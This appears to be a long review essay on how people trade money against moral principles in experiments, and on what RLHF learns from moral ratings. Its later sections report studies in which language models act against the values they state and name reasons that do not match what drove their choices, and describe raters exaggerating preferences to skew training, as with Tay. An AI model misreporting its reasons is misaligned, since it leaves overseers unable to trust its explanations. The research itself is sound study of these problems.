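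To separate duty from social image, researchers could vary both the audience and the probability that a decision counts. Some participants would make a decision that the researchers might shred, and others would read theirs aloud to a committee whether or not it counted. Lowering the probability should increase gifts by about the same amount in both groups if only duty mattered, but by more in front of the committee if social image mattered.

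Chen and Schonger's laboratory experiment varied the probability that a choice would count, without an audience, while the Bonn experiment varied the audience but kept that probability at about one in ten. Chen and Schonger discuss two other experiments that come close, but neither compares shredded choices with watched ones. In one, by Andreoni and Bernheim, the recipients were in the room and could not tell whether the dictator or chance had decided the outcome. Dictators became more generous when their choice was more likely to count, perhaps because a low probability let them blame chance for a small gift.

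Even the combined design could not rule out self-image as an explanation. Researchers could first test how much more selfish each person becomes when given an excuse. If people who don't use the excuse still give more when their decision is unlikely to count, self-image would be a less convincing explanation.

### When refusing may achieve nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, measured how many people refuse money when their refusal probably won't help, as when a member of a firing squad refuses to shoot a prisoner who will die anyway. This tests for absolute principles more directly than the shredder did, because people give up the money for certain and only the benefit is in doubt. In Zurich, both the cost of giving and its benefit depended on whether the decision counted.

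They started from the mouse experiment, in which 46% of people deciding alone took 10 euros and let a mouse die. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person chose whether to take 10 euros without knowing what the others chose. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. In these groups 58.6% of people took it (p = 0.04 for the difference), and every mouse died.

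A consequentialist in a group should refuse only if

(chance that the other seven all refuse) × (how much the death of eight mice matters to them) > 10 euros.

Someone who minds the deaths as much as losing 40 euros should refuse the money only if there is more than a one-in-four chance that everyone else will refuse too. The real chance was tiny, because even if the other seven had refused as often as people deciding alone did, all seven would have refused only about 1% of the time. At those odds, a consequentialist would have had to value the eight mice at roughly 750 euros to turn down the money.

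Yet 41% turned it down. Many of them seem to have been too optimistic about the others rather than unconditionally principled, since about half of all participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that everyone else would refuse. People were more likely to refuse if they thought their refusal was more likely to matter, but 17.9% of those who saw no chance of it mattering still refused. Using a statistical model, Falk and colleagues estimated that 13.6% of participants would refuse whatever they believed about the others, and called them deontologists.

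That label may be too generous, because the figure also includes anyone who made a mistake or wanted to feel innocent. The figure may also leave out some deontologists. Falk and colleagues mention a different kind of Kantian, who asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way and so decides as if alone. Such a person could take the 10 euros in both versions if they didn't care much about one mouse or eight.

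The researchers repeated the experiment, replacing each mouse with a 15-euro donation to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people taking the money rose from 39.7% among those deciding alone to 58.3% in groups, and to about 71% when the same groups played again; no group managed to donate.

In another version, people decided one after another and could see what the others had done. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Far more people, 32%, had stood by a cancelled donation in the group donation game, but there the alternative was only 2 euros for another person. Many people who would stand by a cancelled donation in that case may abandon it when offered 10 euros for themselves.

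The remaining 5% probably underestimates how many people have firm principles, because a duty to help sick children doesn't obviously require anyone to turn down money after the chance to help has gone. A duty not to agree to a killing is more likely to apply even when the killing will happen anyway, but the mouse experiment had no version in which people knew for certain that it would.

### Lives instead of money

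Someone who refuses every cash offer on a list might still accept a higher one. *Paying for Kidneys* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed people about paying kidney donors, using a list with a natural end, the point at which everyone who needs a kidney gets one.

Researchers asked 2,666 US residents to choose between the current ban on paying organ donors and a system that paid them, in each of five scenarios. In the first, paying donors would produce 19,000 transplants a year, about the current number and half of what patients needed. In the last, it would produce 38,000 and meet the whole need.

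| Answers across the five scenarios | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Always in favour of payment | 46% |
| Always opposed | 21% |
| Opposed at first, in favour once there were enough extra transplants | 18% |
| In favour at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

The 21% seem to hold an absolute principle, since they would keep the ban even if lifting it gave every patient a kidney. The 46% are harder to interpret. They supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, so the prospect of more transplants could not win them over, and they may care a great deal about saving lives. Among people who opposed payment at first and changed their answer either once or not at all, nearly half ended up supporting it.

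The details of the payment also affected how many people refused in every scenario. Elías and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of eight systems, which differed in the size of the payment, its form and who paid. The share who always refused was about 10% under one system in which a public agency paid and about 30% under one in which the patient did. A rule that organs must never be for sale would forbid both, so many respondents seem to have objected to a system they thought would be unfair to patients rather than to any sale at all. That is also a moral view, and they may have held it regardless of the number of lives at stake, but a better-designed system could satisfy it.

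Respondents gave up nothing by opposing payment in the survey, so the researchers added a small test with real money. They offered most respondents an extra dollar for letting the researchers donate a dollar to a foundation that supports wider compensation for donors. Among those who always opposed payment, 21.4% accepted, compared with 42.9% of the others. The difference suggests that the survey answers were sincere. But more than half of the others also turned down the dollar, so refusing it is weak evidence of how firmly anyone holds a principle.

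Elías and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which 261 people could lie about a company's earnings in five scenarios with different gains from lying. About a fifth always told the truth, a little under a fifth never did, and 63% changed their answer depending on the gain. In the kidney study, far fewer people changed their answer depending on the number of transplants. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap. In particular, the kidney respondents were deciding what other people may do and had nothing to gain themselves.

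### Selling a belief

Psychologists use the term sacred values for values that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. These include religious beliefs, national identity and the sanctity of human life. Researchers can't ethically pay anyone to violate such a value, so in *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) paid people to sign a statement that contradicted it.

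Forty-three adults chose between 62 pairs of opposing statements. Some pairs were trivial, such as preferring Coke or Pepsi, and others were about belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants could then name a price from $1 to $100 for each answer, or refuse to sell it. Two ten-sided dice set the offer, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. If the offer was higher than the price, the opposite statement went into a document that the participant had to sign at the end.

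On average, people put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, but individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and few named prices near $100. Berns and colleagues infer that people would not have sold many more answers if the limit had been higher. That is plausible for offers of $150, but the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to $10,000. In the mouse experiments, half of those who seemed principled at 10 euros had a price below 50 euros.

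The payment rule makes the refusals even weaker evidence of principle, at least for participants who understood it. They received the average price across all 62 answers, counting unsold answers as zero, rather than the full amount for each answer they sold. Selling one more answer for $100 therefore added only $1.61 to their pay, and refusing to sell one cost them about 80 cents on average. Some participants may have overlooked this, because the instructions told them to value each item between $1 and $100.

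People sold their answers more often than they had said they would, but the hypothetical question involved a bigger commitment than the auction. The hypothetical question was whether they would, for example, accept money to disavow their belief in God for the rest of their lives. In the auction, they only had to give a signature, which bound them to nothing. Someone could refuse the first and agree to the second without contradicting themselves.

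Berns and colleagues also scanned the brains of 32 participants as they read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to moral judgment and recalling rules, but not in areas linked to weighing costs and benefits. The researchers concluded that people treat sacred values as rules. The scans fit that conclusion, but these areas have other functions, including language and thinking about other people's beliefs. Someone who wants to be the kind of person who never endorses killing might also recall a rule when reading a statement about killing.

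People's later answers support the idea of rules more directly. In a follow-up survey 6 to 14 months after the scan, participants gave the same answer 96.4% of the time on values they had refused to sell. They attributed 73% of these choices to right and wrong, compared with 28% of the choices they had put up for sale. Another brain-imaging study, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, found similar stability over six months among supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. These supporters rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They had nothing at stake when they gave these ratings, but the stability is hard to explain if people make up their sacred values on the spot.

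A stable value can still depend on other people. Pincus, LaViers and colleagues (2014), in *The Conforming Brain and Deontological Resolve*, repeated the auction with 77 people and told them how many earlier participants had agreed with each of their answers. Nearly everyone tended to ask for more money to renounce views that more people shared, with refusals counted as the highest price. The reported levels of agreement were real, not randomly assigned, so the popular views may be ones that people already held more firmly. The researchers adjusted for each statement's typical price in the earlier study, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

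## What AI systems learn from people's moral feedback

Suppose a student describes the Bonn choice to an AI system and asks whether to take the 100 euros or have the researchers make the donation. The system could give many different answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for steering AI systems towards better ones. It trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. RLHF therefore begins by measuring people's preferences, including their moral preferences when the question is a moral one.

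### From comparisons to scores

Developers use the raters' choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds. The study of kidney patients used the same formula to estimate each feature's weight.

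Suppose the first answer recommends the donation and the second recommends the cash. If raters split 71 to 29 for the donation, as people did when they only imagined the Bonn choice, the donation answer scores log(71/29), or about 0.90, more than the cash answer. If they split 48 to 52, as people did when real money was at stake, it scores about 0.08 less. Developers then train the AI model to produce high-scoring answers, so the first set of ratings would push it towards recommending the donation, and the second slightly towards recommending the cash.

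The formula does not distinguish disagreement among raters from uncertainty within each rater. A 71 to 29 split gives the same scores whether every rater was unsure or 71 were certain of one answer and 29 were certain of the other.

### What a rating costs the rater

A rater who prefers the donation answer doesn't have to give up 100 euros. In earlier experiments, people who stood to gain money were more generous in imagined choices than in real ones, so we should expect raters to favour more generous advice than they would follow themselves. This would be a serious error in a system meant to predict donations, but it is less clearly an error in one meant to give moral advice.

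The company that pays the raters can usually see their choices, which gives the raters a reason to pick the respectable answer. It is hard to say how strong this effect is. The committee in Bonn had a large effect on the price list but little on the single offer, and comparing two answers is more like the single offer. People may also adjust their answers to what they think an AI values. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe AI particularly values this.

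One comparison among thousands barely changes a reward model, and the theory of image concerns predicts that people care more about how a choice looks when it is unlikely to count. But the finished system may advise many people, and The Unjournal suggests that people whose answers will shape a machine's behaviour have a "moral incentive" even if no money is involved. Raters who believe their answers will have this effect would resemble people in Quebec who thought their survey answers might influence policy. Those people's answers matched the answers of people who paid.

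### Giving up money to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people choose differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing.

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half of the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They drew one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they earned in it. Rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. If all the amounts were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair offer would lose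 about 5 cents on average.

The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session with higher bonuses. They told the other 103 nothing about training. The second experiment added a group whose responses would train an AI that only other people would face. The table shows how much less often the trainers accepted unfair offers. We calculated the differences, in standard deviations, from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

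| Who would face the AI | Trainers | Comparison group | Drop in accepting unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 (p = 0.01) |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 (p < 0.001) |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 (p < 0.001) |

People rejected about as many unfair offers when training an AI for strangers as when training one for themselves (p = 0.69). Treiman and colleagues concluded that people wanted to promote fairness, not only to get better offers later. They also suggested that some participants may have trained the AI for others hoping that others would do the same for them.

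Another version of the experiment weakens both explanations. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the results were very similar when participants learned that nobody in the study would ever face the AI. Rejecting an unfair offer could not have helped anyone in the study, so something else must have changed people's behaviour.

The trainers may have chosen differently because of what was on their screens. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and the comparison group saw neither. A webcam suggests that someone is watching, which may have made the trainers more concerned about what others thought of them. A comparison group that saw the webcam but was told nothing about training would help to separate the effect of the webcam from the effect of training an AI.

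### After the training ends

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants could return for another session, in which they learned that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained the AI earlier still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not.

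The researchers describe this as a habit. It may also reflect self-image, if turning down a dozen stingy offers led people to see themselves as unwilling to accept such treatment. Either way, asking people to train an AI seems to have changed the preferences the researchers were trying to measure.

In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account published by Washington University in St. Louis, Kool was cautious about participants' motives, which the researchers had not asked about. Kool thought participants might not have been considering the future, and that the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

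*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on this. This time, the AI would learn to respond to later proposals from the participants themselves or from other participants. Participants training an AI to respond to their own proposals could earn the most by accepting every offer, which would pay them immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that participants were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

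Earlier research gives this reading some support. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reports that, among 306 people who responded to 20 offers, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking accepted more of them. But a participant could think carefully without trying to maximise profit, for example by deciding that an AI that accepts $1 out of $10 would encourage people to be stingy. So although the experiments are good evidence that most people were not calculating their earnings, they are much weaker evidence that people were not thinking about what was right.

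Outside a laboratory, many people pay no attention to whether their choices train an AI. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to have their choices used for training, but most also declined to read how. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent a similar amount of time reading a detailed notice and a brief one, and their behaviour changed similarly. Because participants chose whether to read, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a company that collects data like this will mix choices from two groups who behave differently.

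### Distorted choices or better evidence?

Treiman and colleagues regard the change in behaviour as a problem for AI systems that are supposed to learn people's ordinary preferences. It clearly is a problem for some purposes, such as predicting which offers people will accept in daily life. A system that had learned from people who knew they were training it would predict too many rejections.

An ordinary responder decides only whether to take $3, but someone training an AI also influences what it will offer other people. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI is built to keep as much of the $10 as possible and learns that 80% of people accept $3 and 90% accept $4. Offering $3 earns it 80% of $7, or $5.60 on average, and offering $4 earns it 90% of $6, or $5.40, so it offers $3. If trainers reject more low offers, so that only 70% accept $3, that offer earns just $4.90 and the AI offers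 $4 instead. The trainers give up a little money by rejecting those offers, but they make the AI's later offers fairer.

On this view, training choices are better evidence than ordinary ones of how people want an AI to behave. They resemble the impartial answers people gave about other people's driverless cars, with the advantage that they cost participants money. The amount was tiny, however, and Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher. Results from the variant in which nobody would face the AI also suggest that many participants were not choosing a rule for others to live under.

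### Why behaviour alone is not enough

An observer who knew exactly how a student would act in every possible situation still could not work out what the student values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by separating a person's values from their planner, meaning whatever turns those values into actions, including any errors. Here are two explanations of a student who takes the 100 euros:

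- The student values the money more, and always chooses what they value more.
- The student values the donation more, and always chooses what they value less.

Watching the student make more choices doesn't help, because reversing both the values and the planner fits each new choice equally well. If *R* stands for the values and *p* for the planner, *p*(*R*) and (−*p*)(−*R*) produce the same behaviour.

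Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds, even by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only two minus signs, so a computer program describing the second explanation is barely longer than one describing the first. Other bad explanations are simpler than the true one. One is that people value exactly what they do in every situation and never make mistakes. A realistic account is longer because it has to include forgetfulness, temptation and false beliefs.

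Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weak point in this argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. They argue that their result holds for any reasonable language, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that humans share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, which they call normative assumptions. An AI would need some of these assumptions because it could not learn them from observation alone.

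The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people make random errors, and make fewer of them as the gap in value between the options grows. It therefore cannot represent a mistake that people make most of the time. If someone sincerely believes that they should donate but gives in and takes the cash four times out of five, the formula scores the cash log(4), or about 1.39, higher than donating, as if the person valued it more.

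Surveys have the same problem, since answering a question is also behaviour. A student who says they would donate may be honest about valuing the patients' lives, or may value looking generous. We need an assumption about honesty to choose between these explanations, just as we need one about temptation to interpret the choice of cash.

### Choosing which moral questions to ask

A developer also has to assume something about the form of a person's preferences, such as whether the person adds up points for each feature of a case. This assumption matters especially in active learning, in which a program aims to learn preferences from far fewer questions by using earlier answers to pick the question that should reveal the most. For example, someone who has always favoured younger kidney patients might next choose between a young patient with a short wait and an older one with a long wait.

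*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two active learning methods with asking random questions. The researchers used simulated people, whose preferences they had programmed and therefore knew.

In one set of simulations, the program used the wrong model of people's preferences. A simulated person might follow a short series of rules, such as "choose the patient with dependents, and if both or neither have any, choose the one who will gain more years", while the program tried to fit a weighted sum. At best, it could find the sum closest to those rules, and its predictions still contained many errors. When the mismatch was large, active learning did about as well as random questions, which makes sense because questions chosen to refine the weights do little to reveal that the person isn't using weights.

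The simulated people also changed their minds. Some simplified their preferences after the first few questions, some took more features into account, and some adopted entirely new values. When there were few features, the better of the two active methods recovered quickly. When there were many features and the change was drastic, neither method did better than random questions, and sometimes they did worse, because they had relied on answers that no longer applied.

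Active learning often asks about close calls, where real people waver most, but the better method still beat random questions when simulated people wavered only in those cases. It lost its advantage when their weights varied a lot from one answer to the next. These results come from simulations, so they show which failures are possible but not how common they are among people. Developers could check for the most serious failure by setting aside some random questions and testing whether the fitted preferences predict the answers.

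### Raters with an agenda

All of this assumes that raters are trying to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that they may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

A rater can gain influence without ever choosing an answer they dislike. Suppose two answers differ by one unit of frankness. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an honest rater who gives frankness a weight of −2 would pick the less frank answer about 88% of the time, and one who gives it a weight of −6 would pick it more than 99% of the time. The first rater can appear to have the second rater's stronger preference by hiding their doubts and picking the less frank answer every time.

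Suppose four raters each give frankness a weight of +1 and a fifth gives it −2. If all five rate honestly, the average is +0.4, so an AI trained to please them on average would be frank. If the fifth rater exaggerates from −2 to −6, the average falls to −0.4 and the AI becomes evasive, even though four of the five raters want it to be frank.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that a single strategic rater can make existing methods perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also proved a limit on strategyproof methods, in which no rater can ever do better by misreporting. With *k* raters, any such method will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the welfare that the best policy would provide. The proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem about voting. A strategyproof method must either always follow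 one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can turn out terribly for everyone else.

### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way around the impossibility by adding assumptions and settling for a method that is nearly strategyproof. They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as frankness and kindness. They also assume that the AI can adjust each feature independently, so that being franker never forces it to be less kind. Their method has four steps:

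1. Fit the Bradley-Terry formula separately to each rater's comparisons, to estimate that rater's weights.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, since a limited number of comparisons leaves some uncertainty.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Judge each possible policy for the AI by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy that does best.

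In the example, the median weight on frankness is +1 whether the fifth rater reports −2 or −6, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Misreporting can still pay a little, because errors in the estimates may shift the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gain is at most a constant times

κ√((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*).

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. κ grows as the rater's questions cover less of what the AI might do. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the limit.

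Using the median loses information about how much people care. If three raters give a feature a weight of +1 and two give it −5, the average is −1.4 but the median is +1. An AI using the median would follow three people with a mild preference and ignore two who object strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the policy approaches the one with the highest average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. But this depends on the median moving close to the average, which wouldn't happen if a minority always cared much more than everyone else, as we would expect on many moral questions.

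The method also needs a lot of data, because it estimates each person's weights separately. Even if all raters have identical preferences, the guaranteed limit on the AI's shortfall is *k* times looser than for a single rater. The assumption about features is also hard to meet, since a frank answer to someone who has behaved badly may have to be a little unkind.

### Paying raters to agree

Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, suggests having people rank several items and paying each person according to how closely their ranking matches that of a randomly chosen peer. Kendall's tau measures this agreement by comparing how the two rankings order each pair of items. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or one third.

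Basing a rater's payment on a peer's answers can reward honesty because a rater's own opinion is a clue to what others think. Yu proves that under a broad class of models, ranking honestly gives raters the best chance of reaching any given level of payment. In one of these models, everyone's ranking is a noisy version of a single shared ranking. The proof has to assume that the peer is honest too.

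A known weakness of such schemes is that raters may earn just as much if they all follow an uninformative rule (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). Yu shows that raters still earn the most by ranking honestly, among strategies that don't depend on how the items are labelled. This excludes agreeing to rank whichever item comes first at the top. A bigger difficulty for moral questions is that people may not share an underlying ranking. A vegetarian who knows that most raters eat meat could expect to earn more by ranking answers about farming as a meat-eater would.

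*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking how reliable ordinary users' ratings are instead of paying for them. Developers show users answers from two AI models, one known to be better, and give more weight to ratings from users who tend to prefer the better model. This should reduce the influence of careless ratings, but it could also reduce the influence of people who disagree with the developers about which model gives better moral advice.

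None of these proposals accounts for raters who want to look good. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care only about how the finished AI behaves, but these raters also benefit from the rating itself. Using the median makes this worse in one respect. A single rater can hardly ever change the median, so they can pick the respectable answer with almost no effect on the AI. If most raters do the same, the median shifts toward that answer. Paying for agreement would strengthen the effect, because a rater who expects others to pick the respectable answer would earn more by picking it too.

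### What an AI should learn

Some researchers want AI systems to learn from what people do. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) describes an AI trained on people's behaviour in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which the onions are closer to the stove for one player than for the other, and players decide whether to act altruistically. Behaviour can reveal customs that people would struggle to put into words, and how much they will give up to help others. Training an AI on the Bonn students' paid choices would also give it a realistic estimate of what can be asked of people. But it would learn their weaknesses along with their values, unless its developers had identified which choices were mistakes.

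Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly relies on what people say is better, as did the program built on answers to the Moral Machine. People's judgments may be better than their behaviour, since someone who often loses their temper can still recognise a patient answer. But people can approve of a sacrifice without having to make it, so an AI trained on their approval may recommend sacrifices that almost nobody would make, even among those who approved of them.

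A third answer is that an AI should learn what people would endorse on reflection, which is close to what Harsanyi called their true preferences. This allows for the fact that people regret some of their choices and change some of their opinions. A student who took the 100 euros and wished the next day that they had donated would probably not want an AI to learn from the first decision alone. But developers would have to decide which facts, arguments and second thoughts should count.

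That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and critics reasonably worry about developers making it for everyone else. But developers who take people's behaviour at face value also make an assumption, that people rarely make systematic mistakes, and those who take ratings at face value assume that raters are honest and informed. Learning from reflection at least makes the assumption easier to see and argue about. Developers who ask raters to reconsider their choices could publish the objections they show the raters, so that others could check whether those objections are fair.

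## Whether AI models act on the values they state

An AI model trained on people's ratings may well advise the Bonn student to give up the 100 euros and save a life, but the same model might keep the money if the student put it in charge of their bank account. Researchers look for such gaps by comparing language models' stated and revealed preferences. They ask a model for a general principle, give it concrete cases where that principle implies a particular choice, and count how often the model chooses differently.

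### From a principle to a case

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and 124 concrete cases to go with them. Four of the questions were about moral dilemmas, and the rest covered risk, fairness, reciprocity and other topics. The researchers told GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick one of two answers for each question and case. They asked every general question in 11 wordings.

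If a model endorses a principle in 9 of the 11 wordings (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 cases (50%), the gap is 32 percentage points. The gap averaged 37 points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. On the moral questions alone, it was 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues left Claude out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions despite the instructions.

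Part of these gaps is probably noise, because each question had only five or six cases on average. If a model's answers varied at random and favoured a principle 80% of the time in both settings, the average gap would still be about 17 points.

Some disagreements between a model's stated principles and its choices aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When put in control of a driverless car, it swerved into one person to save five but would not swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the principle, although the general question was only about sacrificing one person. A strict utilitarian would swerve both times, but many people think a sacrifice is justified only if the benefit is large enough.

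In another general question, the researchers asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. They then had the model choose a partner itself, as Peter in one case and as Kate in the other. Someone can believe that most people put looks first without doing so themselves, so comparing the two choices is more revealing than comparing either with the general answer. Peter and Kate had the same income and were equally attractive, yet GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. When the researchers asked it to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender.

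Gu and colleagues also concluded that context affects GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. They based this on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is the share of wordings in which the model endorses the principle, and *q* is the share of cases in which it follows it. The average score was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. But the formula uses the same counts of answers as the simple gap, so it gives no more information about a model's reasoning. It is also very sensitive to unanimous answers. As the researchers calculate it, a model that follows a principle in half the cases scores 0.24 if it endorsed the principle in 10 of the 11 wordings, and 1.20 if it endorsed it in all 11.

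### When a model may decline to choose

Claude's neutral answers may have been evasive, or Claude may have had no general preference to report. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models may answer that two options are equal or that it depends. They had 24 models rank 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, in two ways. For the stated ranking, they asked which value in each possible pair should generally take priority. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI must choose between two actions, for example while monitoring a clinical trial. They counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, then ranked the values with a rating system like the one used in chess.

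The table shows how well the two rankings agreed.

| May decline when stating values | May decline in the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Yes | No | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline to rank two values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings, so the second row compares the dilemmas only with priorities that a model stated when it could have declined. Forcing a choice mixes these with picks that the model would otherwise have declined to make, much as the Moral Machine does by making visitors choose a victim.

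Some models declined to choose in nearly all the dilemmas, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking, so the third row does not show that models contradict themselves. The 0.7 is the better measure of whether Llama acts on the priorities it states firmly, but it does not reflect how seldom models state a priority firmly.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that order strictly. This rarely helped and often reduced agreement, consistently so for the Claude models.

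### Whether models name the right reasons

A model could choose consistently and still misreport why. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. After choosing, the model said which attribute had mattered most. The choices involved trade-offs similar to those in moral dilemmas, but were not moral dilemmas themselves.

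Freedman and Toni used choices from 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using the same kind of formula as the study of kidney patients. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and durability a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on both. Efficacy then counts more toward choosing A, so a model that chooses A and names durability as its reason has given the wrong reason by this measure.

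On 100 new problems, the weights predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named as its reason matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches occurred 42% of the time when the top two attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11% when one was clearly ahead.

In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, the researchers then removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36%. The inferred reason was therefore usually the better guide to the choice, though the stated reason was often relevant too.

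Models also struggle to describe how they make trade-offs with more moral weight. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the models how bad it is to miss an illness compared with diagnosing one that isn't there. The weights the models gave these two errors implied their actual decisions in 24% to 60% of cases, while weights estimated from their behaviour did so in 61% to 82%. The estimated weights had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. The difference was largest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and almost disappeared for Llama, whose most accurate stated weights matched 60% of its decisions.

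### What carries over from people

On some of these tests, people don't act on their stated values much more consistently than models do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people born in the United States a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, followed by everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each dilemma offered four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between stated values and the values expressed in the chosen actions was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. With only ten values to compare, that difference is small.

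The models were much more like one another than people were. In the dilemmas, any two models' choices had a correlation of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Agreement among ten models is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people, because the models may have learned the same answers from similar training.

A model's apparent concern for others also depends on how researchers ask, as did the share of Bonn students willing to give up 100 euros. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in questionnaire-style tasks than in strategic games.

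A Bonn student who chose the donation could go home without 100 euros, but a model loses nothing by swerving an imaginary car. Its "revealed" preference in a text scenario is therefore closer to a person's answer to an imagined dilemma than to a paid choice. A mismatch between the principle a model states and its choice in a particular case can still show that the principle is vague or that irrelevant details sway the model, but not what the model would give up for the principle.

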